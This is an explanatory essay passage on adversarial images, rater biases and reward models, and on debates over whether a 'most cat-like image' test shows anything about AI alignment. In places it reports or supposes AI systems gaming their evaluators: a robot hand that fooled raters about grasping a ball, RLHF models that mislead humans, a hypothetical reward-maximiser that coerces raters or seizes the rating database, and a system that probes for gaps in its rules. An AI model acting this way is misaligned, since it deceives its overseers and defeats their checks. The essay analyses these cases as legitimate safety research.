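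Participants saw two altered versions of one picture side by side, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like the label. Each person made 96 of these choices, plus eight with an obvious answer to check attention. The table describes the three main experiments using "cat", though each also covered other labels. The percentages are 95% intervals for how often people chose the version the networks favoured, averaged over the four limits.

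| The two versions | Participants | Agreed with the networks | Another possible explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cat picture altered to raise the cat score, and the same picture altered to lower it | 389 | 53–55% | One version may simply be sharper |
| A picture of something else altered to raise the cat score, and the same picture with that alteration mirrored left to right | 396 | 55–57% | One version may look more distorted |
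| A picture of something else altered towards "cat", and the same picture altered towards "truck" | 389 | 55–57% | The question makes little sense, so people may interpret it differently |

The experiments make up for each other's weaknesses fairly well. In the last one, people tended to pick one version when asked which was more cat-like and the other when asked which was more truck-like. Sharpness or distortion can't explain that, because the two pictures were the same both times. The effect also didn't come from a few unusual pictures.

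The effect was small, though. When no colour value moved by more than 2 levels, people in the last experiment agreed with the networks 52% of the time, while a neural network not used to make the alterations agreed 85.3% of the time. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) suggest in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that the brain picks up a hint of cat too weak for the person to notice.

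People can choose the altered picture slightly more often than chance without seeing a cat in it. When participants classified altered pictures one at a time, they still saw the omelette, with few errors, even at the limit of 16 levels. Nearly 400 people making 96 choices each are enough to detect a preference of two percentage points, but twenty taskers are too few. If each of the twenty has a 52% chance of choosing the altered omelette, it will win the vote only about 57% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss.

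Adding a "neither" option or asking a yes/no question first would fix most of this, since either would remove the omelettes. The lean could still matter near the end of a search, when taskers compare two excellent tabbies that would both pass. A 52% preference corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of only 0.08, but the best candidates may be that close. More time wouldn't help, because participants already had as much as they wanted, and a new group of taskers would probably lean the same way. Shrinking or rotating the pictures isn't reliable either, since Veerabadran and colleagues designed the alterations to keep working on the networks after such changes. The simplest protection is to treat finalists this close as tied.

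If looking like a cat is response-dependent, the lean might not be a mistake, because a hint of cat could make a picture very slightly more cat-like. But it would be strange to tell people who felt they were choosing arbitrarily that one omelette had looked more like a cat to them.

Future alterations may also sway people more. When another 396 people compared alterations computed with two kinds of network, they favoured those from self-attention networks. These networks relied more on shape, and their alterations tended to follow the edges in the picture.

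### Brief looks and larger changes

People are easier to mislead when they see a picture briefly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flashing patterns that cut off further processing. The participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The alterations were visible this time, at up to 32 levels. As a control, the researchers turned each alteration upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but broke its match with the picture. In a later analysis of the same experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues found that the matched alterations raised the error rate 4 to 9 percentage points above the control's.

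Damage to the picture could explain extra errors, so Elsayed and colleagues also ran trials in which both labels were wrong. For example, someone sorting cats from dogs might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog". People chose the targeted label more often than chance, but the effect was clear only when they answered quickly.

A later test was less encouraging about giving people more time. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time on the cat-or-dog task, the participants made errors on 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the controls. The 4.6-point difference is within the range found with brief viewing. Some of the difference may come from alterations that covered the parts of the animal people needed to see.

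The researchers could call these answers mistakes because they knew what each original photograph showed. Elsayed and colleagues point out that work on fooling people with unlimited time will need a better standard of truth than human labels. A search for the most cat-like image has the same problem, since there may be no original photograph to check the result against.

With larger changes, most people report a different animal. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) computed alterations with a classifier trained to resist small perturbations, much like the one Santurkar and colleagues used to draw pictures. They limited the total change to 30 units. Two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130. Spread evenly, 30 units would move every colour value by about 20 levels out of 255. People saw each picture for a fifth of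 a second and chose among nine animal groups, including cats, dogs and crabs.

When images were altered only to disrupt the original label, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched it. When images were altered toward a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size made using an ordinary classifier had almost no effect. The disruption changed little between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, though even 800 milliseconds is too short to study a picture.

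A dog photograph altered until most people answer "cat" may look like a cat by then. That is a mistake only if the goal is a picture of an actual cat, rather than an image that looks like one. People also had to choose one of nine options and couldn't answer "none of these", which exaggerates the result somewhat. When Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise, people chose the intended animal 70% of the time, even though the images of some animals were often unconvincing.

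In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found the same problem in earlier claims that people can guess a machine's label for a strange picture. People seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and the short list of options helped them. When the researchers controlled for the options, the choice of pictures and other details of the design, agreement with the machines fell nearly to chance.

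None of this justifies replacing taskers with a robust classifier. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, while the majority choice among the other participants matched them 85% to 87% of the time.

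The classifiers' low figure follows largely from the design. When two classifiers give opposite answers and a person must pick one of those answers, exactly one classifier matches, so the average has to be 50%. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which had no part in making the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, whereas two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. People therefore share something about these categories that even robust classifiers lack.

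### Exaggerated cats

People can also see an unusual cat clearly and still prefer it. Biologists call an artificial object a supernormal stimulus if it provokes a stronger response than the natural thing it imitates. The standard example comes from Niko Tinbergen's work on herring gulls. Chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. In his experiments, they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head.

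Peak shift is a related effect that appears after an animal learns to tell two things apart. In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a 550-nanometre light but not at one with a slightly longer wavelength. The birds later pecked most at a light of about 540 nanometres, which had never earned them food. Pigeons trained only on the 550-nanometre light pecked most at that wavelength.

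A common explanation is that the birds learn two tendencies, one to respond near the rewarded light and another to hold back near the unrewarded one. The difference between the two is greatest on the far side of the rewarded light. The same reasoning can apply to cats. Let *x* be how short the muzzle is, in standard deviations, with the typical cat at 0 and a similar animal with a longer muzzle, such as a small fox, at −1. Suppose that learning about foxes counts half as much as learning about cats:

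response(*x*) = e^(−*x*²/2) − ½ e^(−(*x* + 1)²/2)

The response is about 0.70 for the typical cat and peaks at about 0.74 when *x* is 0.29, so the favourite is a cat with a slightly shorter muzzle than normal. If the other animal were at −2, the peak would be at only *x* = 0.11, because confusion would be less likely. In this model, people who learned about cats by distinguishing them from teapots would show hardly any shift. The response falls almost to zero by *x* = 3, so peak shift alone predicts a mild exaggeration rather than a grotesque one.

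A search that works in small steps might go further. If each round's winner has eyes 2% larger than the last, the eyes double in size after 35 rounds. The taskers would have to keep preferring the larger eyes, and under the model they wouldn't. But someone who has spent an hour looking at large-eyed cats may come to see them as normal. We can only guess how strong this effect would be for cat pictures.

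Giving taskers more time won't remove an exaggeration that they like. If they have got used to the pictures, it may help to bring in new taskers or to show ordinary photographs in every round. But if the preference comes from how most people learned to recognise cats, new taskers will share it. If the tester wants a typical cat, it is more dependable to ask a better question, such as "Could this be a photograph of an ordinary cat?", which doesn't reward enormous eyes.

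### Whose taste the average reflects

The average rating for a group can be accurate and still be far from the rating almost any member gave. Suppose 20 taskers rate three cat pictures from 1 to 10. One group loves the cartoon and hardly accepts a hairless cat as a cat, while the other group feels roughly the opposite. The last three columns show the average rating for different numbers of cartoon lovers.

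| Picture | Cartoon lovers | Other group | 12 of 20 love cartoons | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartoon cat | 10 | 3 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Hairless cat | 2 | 10 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Tabby half under a blanket | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Replacing four cartoon lovers with four people from the other group changes the winner from the cartoon to the hairless cat, though nobody has changed their mind. With equal groups, the hairless cat and the tabby have the same average, although half the taskers reject the hairless cat and nobody feels strongly about the tabby. Pairwise choices have the same weakness. The cartoon and the hairless cat would split the vote 10 to 10, but twenty undecided people might produce the same split.

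More time won't help these taskers, who already know what they think, and using other raters would only change the share in each group. The missing information is in the individual ratings. Their standard deviation is 4 for the hairless cat and 0 for the tabby, so a tester who keeps every rating can see that taskers disagree about the hairless cat and can report a winner for each group. A reward model trained on the averages can't recover that disagreement.

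The LAION aesthetic predictor, which several of the training experiments used as a reward or a check, shows how widely one pooled taste can spread. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited it on three large collections, including LAION's own set of about 1.2 billion web images, which the predictor had already filtered. Developers often use a stricter subset with scores of at least 6.5 out of 10, which keeps about one image in 1,900. Images whose captions mention women were more likely than average to pass, while those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. The audit used captions because they could be counted at that scale, though they are an imperfect guide to what a picture shows.

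The predictor also gives high scores to only a narrow range of art. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 177 scored at least 6.5, and nearly all of these were paintings, photographs or Japanese woodblock prints. In a second art collection, 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic Paris street scenes, scored at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Pablo Picasso and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings.

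Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor favours Western and Japanese art. None of the museum's 6,191 images of art from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas reached 6. But only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative art reached 6.5, and the two departments' median scores were 4.71 and 4.72. Much of the gap may therefore come from the predictor scoring flat pictures higher than photographs of objects. Either way, filtering a dataset by these scores still removes the African objects.

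The predictor was trained on ratings from a narrow group of people. About 60% of the training images came from an English-language photography contest site, where pictures averaged around 210 ratings each. Most of the rest were AI-generated pictures with a median of one rating each, and 50 volunteers supplied 87.4% of those ratings. LAION's founder chose how to combine the sources partly by his own taste. The contest data recorded how votes were spread, and the researchers who collected the data had found that pictures with divided votes tended to be unconventional. Training on the average ratings discarded the information about spread.

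A pooled preference can override what someone asks for. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, took 300 captions of ordinary scenes and had an AI model rewrite each one to request qualities that people usually rate badly, such as blur, darkness or a lonely mood. Image generators made one picture from each version, and reward models scored both pictures against the rewritten caption. CLIP, which has no preference training, gave the higher score to the picture made from the rewritten caption 91% of the time. The figure was 85% for PickScore, 76% for ImageReward, 57% for HPSv2.1 and 38% for HPSv3.

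Another AI model supplied the correct answers, though it agreed well with people in a check. The picture from the rewritten request was the correct choice in roughly nine or more of every ten pairs, so any model that favored strange pictures would have scored well. That makes CLIP's 91% less impressive, but HPSv3's result is still poor, because it usually chose the conventional picture when the request asked for the opposite.

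HPSv3's raters had said which pictures they preferred, and few people prefer blur, so its scoring wasn't exactly a mistake. Even a score that matched those preferences perfectly would penalise a photograph of a wet, miserable cat in bad light. Generators trained on such scores can show the same bias. Guo and colleagues tested one trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP, and in about 64% of cases its picture for the unusual request fitted that request no better than its ordinary picture did.

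For the cat test, the best fix is again to ask raters how cat-like a picture is instead of how much they like it. A wider range of raters would make the pooled taste less narrow, but it would still be one taste, and averaging over more people could make unconventional pictures even less likely to win.

### What no single picture can show

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by having people compare short video clips of what the robots did. One robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Instead, it learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it seemed to the evaluators to be holding the ball. The evaluators described what they saw accurately, but the clip didn't show how far the hand was from the ball.

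In that case a better view was enough. The researchers added thick lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, and a second camera would probably have worked too. Watching the original clip for longer or showing it to other people would have helped much less.

Later work found a similar problem with written answers, where it is harder to give raters a better view. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained language models on human feedback and then had people with limited time judge the answers. People accepted wrong answers more often after this training, although the models hadn't become better at the tasks. People with more time or expertise might catch more of those errors, since the evidence is often available.

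Errors that taskers miss are less of a concern when a tester only wants an image that looks like a cat, because success depends only on how the image looks. Other claims about the image or the generator that made it need evidence beyond ratings of a single picture.

| What the tester wants to know | More time | A better question | Other raters | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
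| Was there a real cat? | Helps only if there is a visible slip | No | A vet may notice impossible anatomy | A reliable record of how the image was made |
| Does it copy a training picture? | No | No | Only someone who knows the original | A search through the training pictures |
| Can the generator make many different cats? | No | Yes, if taskers see many pictures together | No | A large sample of its output |

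A copied photograph of a real cat would deserve its high rating, but even a near-copy would be a poor answer if the tester wanted to know whether an AI could find a cat-like image that nobody had given it. A computer can compare the highest-rated image with the training pictures, but outsiders usually can't run that check because many companies don't publish those pictures. Even with access, somebody has to decide how similar two cat pictures may be before one counts as a copy.

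Variety is easier to check. A generator that makes the same good picture of a tabby every time would get excellent ratings if each tasker saw only one picture. Showing each tasker a sheet of 20 pictures and asking whether any two are the same would often reveal this. If the generator could make only 100 different pictures, all equally likely, a sheet of 20 would contain a repeat about 87% of the time. With 1,000 different pictures, this falls to about 17%, so the tester would need larger sheets or more of them.

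Repeats are also only the simplest way for a collection to lack variety. People comparing two cats may usually choose the more colourful and detailed one without wanting every cat picture to look like that. Each choice concerns only two pictures, so testers can't learn which collection people would prefer by adding up the choices, however many there are. They have to show people two collections and ask which one they prefer.

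## Deciding what a pass or a failure shows about AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. People can recognise human values, like the look of a cat, more easily than they can write them down, so developers try to teach both through examples and ratings. If a machine can learn what a cat looks like well enough that a hard search for the most cat-like image still finds a cat, perhaps it can learn values that well too. People who disagree about the danger from advanced AI have argued over this inference since at least 2022, usually using faces rather than cats as the example.

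### Faces with noses

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) disputed Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving one component of human value out of a machine's goals could ruin the result. For example, a machine that valued everything people value except variety might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated forever.

Grace answered that a face also stops looking like a face without its nose, but models trained on faces don't leave out noses. A child drawing from memory makes that kind of mistake, and so does a person writing down human values from memory. A model trained on a lot of data makes smaller errors, and Yudkowsky's examples provide little evidence about those.

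Grace called the distance between the intended values and the learned ones *d*. It needn't be zero, because people's values also differ, and a machine whose values differ from yours no more than other people's do would rule the future no worse than those people would. More data should shrink *d*. She made an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its trainers want, since its real values could be almost anything.

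Her evidence was a website of generated faces, almost none of them visibly deformed, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. She showed eight faces without cherry-picking. These are weak evidence about rare failures, because a generator that fails 31% of the time would still produce eight good faces in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence would require looking at about three million faces, which takes 2,500 hours at three seconds each.

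Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, had a different objection, which was that nobody had asked the generator for the "faciest" possible image. He was worried about systems that maximise, and a face generator samples instead. Before he drew any comfort from the analogy, he wanted to see the supposedly most face-like image look human.

One reader replied that "faciest" could harmlessly mean the face at the densest point in a generator's latent space, which is the space of its possible inputs. StyleGAN, the generator from the slider experiment with faces, makes a face from a list of random numbers. Each number comes from a bell curve centred on zero, so the densest point is the list of all zeros. The reader entered that list into one version of StyleGAN and got an ordinary human face. The reader also asked why it would matter if Soares instead meant the image that maximises a classifier's face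 score, since nobody uses a face generator that way.

Another reader answered that someone who wants a really good essay wants the one they would judge best, not the most probable one. This seems right, and it limits what the all-zeros face can show. That face is at most a very typical one, and a system meant to do better than people usually do has to look for something other than the typical.

### Why nobody runs the search

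Ege Erdil debated Grace's argument with Ronny Fernandez, who thought it one of the strongest parts of her essay. Erdil thought it one of the weakest, although he said he was less worried about AI than Grace was. He argued that people don't hold a classifier fixed and search for the most human-like face because they know the result would look unrealistic. To him, the example shows what happens when someone connects a powerful search to a model that is reliable only on familiar inputs. A model's ability to draw convincing faces doesn't show that such a search could safely rely on what the model scores as a face.

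Erdil also thought that Grace's analogy ignored the harm a single mistake can do, which good average performance doesn't limit. If a face generator fails once in a million pictures, the developers lose nothing and learn about a fault they can fix. A system with the same error rate that makes a million important decisions has a 63% chance of making at least one error, and if that error is bad enough, nobody will be able to fix it.

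Fernandez came to accept that the analogy had a gap, because people can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly but can't judge every action a system takes in the world. His example was a machine that guards a diamond. There are many ways to make a missing diamond seem to be in its room, and a person watching would call all of them a success.

### Improving the scorer along with the generator

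A reader of the debate objected that Erdil was criticising a design nobody has to build. A planning system could work like an image generator that follows a classifier's guidance. One model proposes realistic sequences of actions, and a second model steers the proposals towards good results. For pictures of cats, such a system samples from

*p*ₛ(*x*) = P(*x*) · P(cat | *x*)^*s* / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1 and *s* sets the strength of the guidance. At *s* = 1, Bayes' rule turns this into P(*x* | cat), the ordinary distribution of cat pictures. The formula matches the one for training with a KL penalty, with ln P(cat | *x*) as the reward and *s* in place of 1/β, so raising *s* has the same effect as lowering β.

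Suppose one picture in 100 shows an ordinary cat and one in a billion shows a cat with three faces. Suppose also that the classifier gives the ordinary cat a probability of 0.98 and the three-faced cat 0.9999. At *s* = 1, the system draws almost ten million ordinary cats for every three-faced one. The two become equally common only at an *s* of about 800. This supports the reader's claim that more computing power doesn't by itself make such a system produce monsters. But the strength of the guidance still matters. A participant in the same argument reported that increasing it in planning systems of this kind gives plans that score higher but are less realistic.

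The reader thought the dangerous failure was a different one, in which the generator is excellent and the scorer is poor. Asked for a happy person, such a system might return a perfectly realistic picture of a corpse. If the system produced plans instead of pictures, an unrealistic plan would fail when someone tried it, but a realistic plan for the wrong thing would work. The reader proposed continually retraining the scorer as the generator improves, and testing the system in a closed simulation first. Very accurate image classifiers existed for years before generators could draw convincing pictures, which the reader took as a sign that judging results is easier than producing them.

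That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. The early classifiers were accurate on photographs, but Hong and colleagues found that a popular reward model did no better than chance at recognising artefacts in generated pictures. Retraining the scorer also requires new labels. If people provide them, the scorer can learn to recognise the corpse, but not faults that people overlook.

The formula also shows that the protection comes from ordinary cats being ten million times more common than three-faced ones among the pictures the generator has learned to make. If the picture we wanted were as rare as the faulty one, that factor would be 1 and only the score would determine which won. One critic predicted that it would be very hard or impossible to get good faces by following a classifier if the generator had been trained on every kind of image except faces. Erdil similarly argued that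 a system staying close to what people would do can't find a plan that no person would have thought of, and such plans are much of the reason for wanting a superhuman system. The reader replied that the system could learn from its own simulated plans as well as from human ones. It could, but then the plans it treated as normal would include many that no person had checked.

The same critic expected bad results even if an army of perfect human labellers replaced the learned scorer. People can't easily tell whether a described state of the world is good, or whether a plan would lead to it. If a task is hard enough, faking it convincingly may be easier than doing it, and the labellers would approve the fake. This problem doesn't arise for a picture that only has to look like a cat, because a convincing fake would be a success.

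### Learning the raters' mistakes

The dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes and examines a stronger claim by Yudkowsky about human raters. He says raters make systematic errors, ones regular enough to describe and predict, so the best explanation of their answers includes the errors. A model that has learned the answers perfectly has also learned which mistakes earn a higher rating, and he says a system that perfectly maximises the ratings will kill the people who give them.

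The first half of this follows from the way reward models learn. Suppose taskers choose the worse picture 90% of the time in 1% of pairs. On those pairs, a reward model that gives the truly better picture a 90% chance of winning has an average loss of 2.08, while a model that predicts the taskers' mistake has a loss of 0.33. The difference over the whole dataset is less than 0.02, but the model that has learned the mistake always has the lower loss, and with enough data training will produce that model. Random errors cause much less trouble because they have no pattern to learn.

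One speaker in the dialogue asks why this should be lethal, since a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would presumably lose only a little value in a few places. The other replies that "bias" is a misleading word, because in many situations ratings are spectacularly far from what people want. The everyday examples are milder. Queues might take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of the memory of it, and people underestimate how much a long commute will affect their happiness. A reader adds that most people would say no price is too high to save a child from leukaemia, and a system that acted on that answer would spend everything on one child.

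These examples show that ratings of happiness are poor, but not that maximising them kills anyone. To reach that conclusion, the second speaker also relies on the system coming to aim at the rating process itself, because doing so earned the most reward in training. Once such a system has enough power, it could put the raters in mechanical suits that press the approval button, or take over the software and fill the database with good ratings.

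The first speaker objects that trainers would punish this behaviour in simulations. The second answers that a system with a detailed picture of its own training would learn only that tricking simulated raters displeases the real raters, who give the actual score. When the system can reach the real raters, the same reasoning favours tricking them. The first speaker isn't fully convinced, and suggests that a simpler aversion to hurting people, learned before the system understood its training, might survive. The argument depends heavily on the system planning from an accurate model of how it earns reward. It also assumes a system that maximises ratings, and the second speaker notes that it leaves open whether training on rated examples produces such a system.

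An image search resembles the first part of this story much more than the second. It can learn that taskers overlook a fifth leg, but it can't put them in mechanical suits because it controls only the picture.

### Accuracy on every image

The same dialogue contains a principle that applies directly to the cat test: Goodhart problems arise from being badly wrong somewhere, and an approximation that is accurate everywhere doesn't have them. This has a short proof. Let *V*(*x*) be how cat-like an image really is and *U*(*x*) its score, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. Let *u* be the image with the highest score and *v* the most cat-like image. Then

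*V*(*u*) ≥ *U*(*u*) − ε ≥ *U*(*v*) − ε ≥ *V*(*v*) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no image scores higher than *u*. If scores on a 1-to-10 scale are never off by more than half a point, *u* is within one point of the best possible image, however long the search runs.

The proof assumes more than it needs. It only requires that the scorer not overrate any image by more than ε and not underrate the single best image by more than ε. The scorer can underrate every other good cat image by any amount without affecting the result. A low average error does not guarantee either condition.

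At the age of 20, the first speaker tried to read as many pages per day as possible, and ended up with lighter books and little of what the reading was for. This looks like a counterexample because light books are ordinary, so the trouble seems to come from an ordinary rough measure. But a page count badly overrates light books, so ε was already large before the speaker began choosing books by page count.

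Another reader disputes that large errors always spoil a search. Suppose the score is the true value plus an independent error. If extremely high true values are more common than equally large errors, selecting more strongly for high scores keeps improving the result without limit. The same can happen when extreme values of both are rare enough. When large errors are more common, stronger selection can stop improving the result. For example, if cat-likeness follows a bell curve, about one image in a billion is at least six standard deviations more cat-like than average. If one in a million receives an error that large, a score that high is roughly a thousand times more likely to come from an error than from a very cat-like image.

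A further reply questions the independence assumption. In the worrying cases, the score and the target are different functions that happen to agree on familiar inputs but differ most where the score is highest. The reader who proposed the result conceded that independence is an extremely strong assumption. It fails for the three-faced cat, since the extra faces cause both the high score and the error. It is more plausible when a tasker clicks the wrong button.

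### Imperfect generalisation

In the 2025 essay behind the talk, Carlsmith accepts much of the pessimists' case but thinks their conclusion doesn't follow. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that current methods will give AI systems a mix of strange motives that happened to earn reward in training. They argue that the world that best satisfied those motives would be worthless to people, and that superintelligent systems would be able to bring it about. Carlsmith points out that a similar argument would apply to any motives that aren't exactly right, whether strange or not. He also grants that extreme optimisation of slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a world of roughly no value.

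But he doesn't think anyone should try to build a system they would trust with that much optimisation. He wants systems that follow instructions safely, which he thinks leaves more room for error. He compares them to image classifiers. Altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool a classifier, yet classifiers are reliable enough for real use, including on pictures unlike those in their training data. So finding an input that makes a system behave strangely isn't enough to predict a catastrophe. The system would also have to meet such an input in practice and respond in a catastrophic way.

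The questioner at the talk, who had said that classifiers learn but never search, thought more capable systems might search much more. The questioner applied the worry to people too. Two people can agree about nearly every ordinary choice and still disagree about the best of a vast number of strange options, because a hard search finds the options on which they differ. Carlsmith replied that intense search is a reason to be scared about how a system will generalise.

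He proposes solving this by giving systems motives that reject certain actions, instead of an outcome to maximise. On this model, an honest person won't lie now, even if refusing will lead to five lies later, and doesn't search for the most honest sentence possible. The system would sort proposed actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, much as a classifier sorts ordinary photographs, and small errors might do little harm.

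How much a rule's rare errors matter depends on why the system proposes forbidden actions. Suppose a rule wrongly lets through one forbidden action in 10,000. If a system happens to propose one forbidden action a day, the rule will fail about once in 27 years. If the system has a goal that the rule obstructs, and tries 100,000 forbidden actions to find one that gets through, it will almost certainly succeed. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem. He expects that people will want at least some systems to pursue long-term results with determination, and such systems would have a reason to look for ways around their rules. He would also restrict the dangerous options a system has, and he calls it extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives in systems smarter than people.

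### What each result is evidence for

ChatGPT's plain cat is compatible with nearly everything these people believe. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI system's concept of a cat would survive a heavy search. When asked for the most cat-like image, a system that samples might return a plain cat 99% of the time if its concept is robust and 97% of the time if it isn't. Seeing the plain cat should then raise the tester's estimate from 50% to 50.5%.

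A heavy search against the system's own score is much more informative. Suppose it would end in a cat 90% of the time if the concept is robust, allowing for faults in the search, and 20% of the time if it isn't. A pass would then raise the estimated chance that the concept is robust from 50% to about 82%. These percentages are guesses, but the gap between the two tests doesn't depend much on the exact figures.

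What a pass or a failure shows also depends on where the scores come from. A search that uses a reward model's scores, with taskers checking the winning image, tests what the reward model has learned. If taskers provide the scores instead, the search tests human ratings, and the AI system may only be proposing variations.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot returns a plain cat on request | The system can draw typical cats | Whether any score inside it would survive a search |
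| A search against an ordinary classifier returns a mutant | That classifier badly overrates some images | Whether a better scorer would do the same |
| A heavy search against a reward model returns what new taskers call a cat | The model learned the concept well enough for that search | Longer searches, and mistakes that the taskers share |
| A heavy search against taskers' choices returns a cat, even after careful study | Ratings can withstand that search when the result is fully visible | Targets that raters can't see |
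| The same search returns something that careful viewers reject | Ratings can fail even on an easy target | Whether better questions and conditions would have prevented it |

The first result would have been striking in 2009, when Grace thinks the plan was closer to writing down values from memory. It counts against the expectation that machines would have trouble learning complicated concepts at all. Erdil says this expectation was never the reason for concern, since a machine that couldn't learn complicated things wouldn't be dangerous. His opponent says that many people did expect such trouble in 2007, and that Yudkowsky doubted such methods could learn human values well enough to make a safe goal. If so, generated faces are some evidence against that doubt, though they don't answer Soares's objection.

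The last result would be the most worrying of the five, because the cat test is an easy case for human ratings. For the same reason, a pass is only weak evidence about harder targets.

### Goals whose results people can't inspect

Some lessons from images should apply to almost any target. Goodhart's law and the problem of mistakes that all raters share don't depend on the scores being about pictures. Staying close to familiar results also helps with other targets, as long as the result we want is familiar too.

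Most of the test's reassuring features are specific to it. A medicine or a bridge design can impress every rater and still do harm years later. A failed picture does no harm, and the tester can delete it. A picture also doesn't change anything outside itself, while a system that acts in the world may be able to change what its raters see. A system that has learned what a cat looks like may use that knowledge for any purpose. Several of Grace's critics expect an advanced AI to understand human values very well and doubt only that it will act on them, and a picture can't settle that doubt.

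Partial information is the easiest of these differences to study. *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024) discusses a paper by Leon Lang, Emmons and other colleagues about learning from human evaluators who see only part of what happened. A tester could add the same difficulty to the cat test by covering the right half of every image. Taskers would choose between left halves, the search would optimise for their choices, and a separate group would judge the full versions of the winning images.

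If the search changes raw pixels, nothing pushes the hidden half towards a cat, so it would probably stay noise. An image generator would probably complete the cat anyway, because realistic pictures with half a cat on the left usually have the other half on the right. In that case, the tester could add a small penalty for detail, so that a blank right half scores slightly better than a finished one. This would resemble a system that saves effort on work that nobody checks. The tester could also repeat the experiment with longer searches to measure how the gap grows between what the taskers approved and what they got.

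The experiment works only because someone can uncover the other half. When a plan's effects take decades, nobody can uncover them in time. The speakers in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* consider one substitute, giving raters a way to find out everything the system knows. The first speaker thinks this might make ratings safe enough. The second says only "maybe", partly because the system might never think about the effects of its plan that people would most dislike, so raters couldn't learn about them from it.
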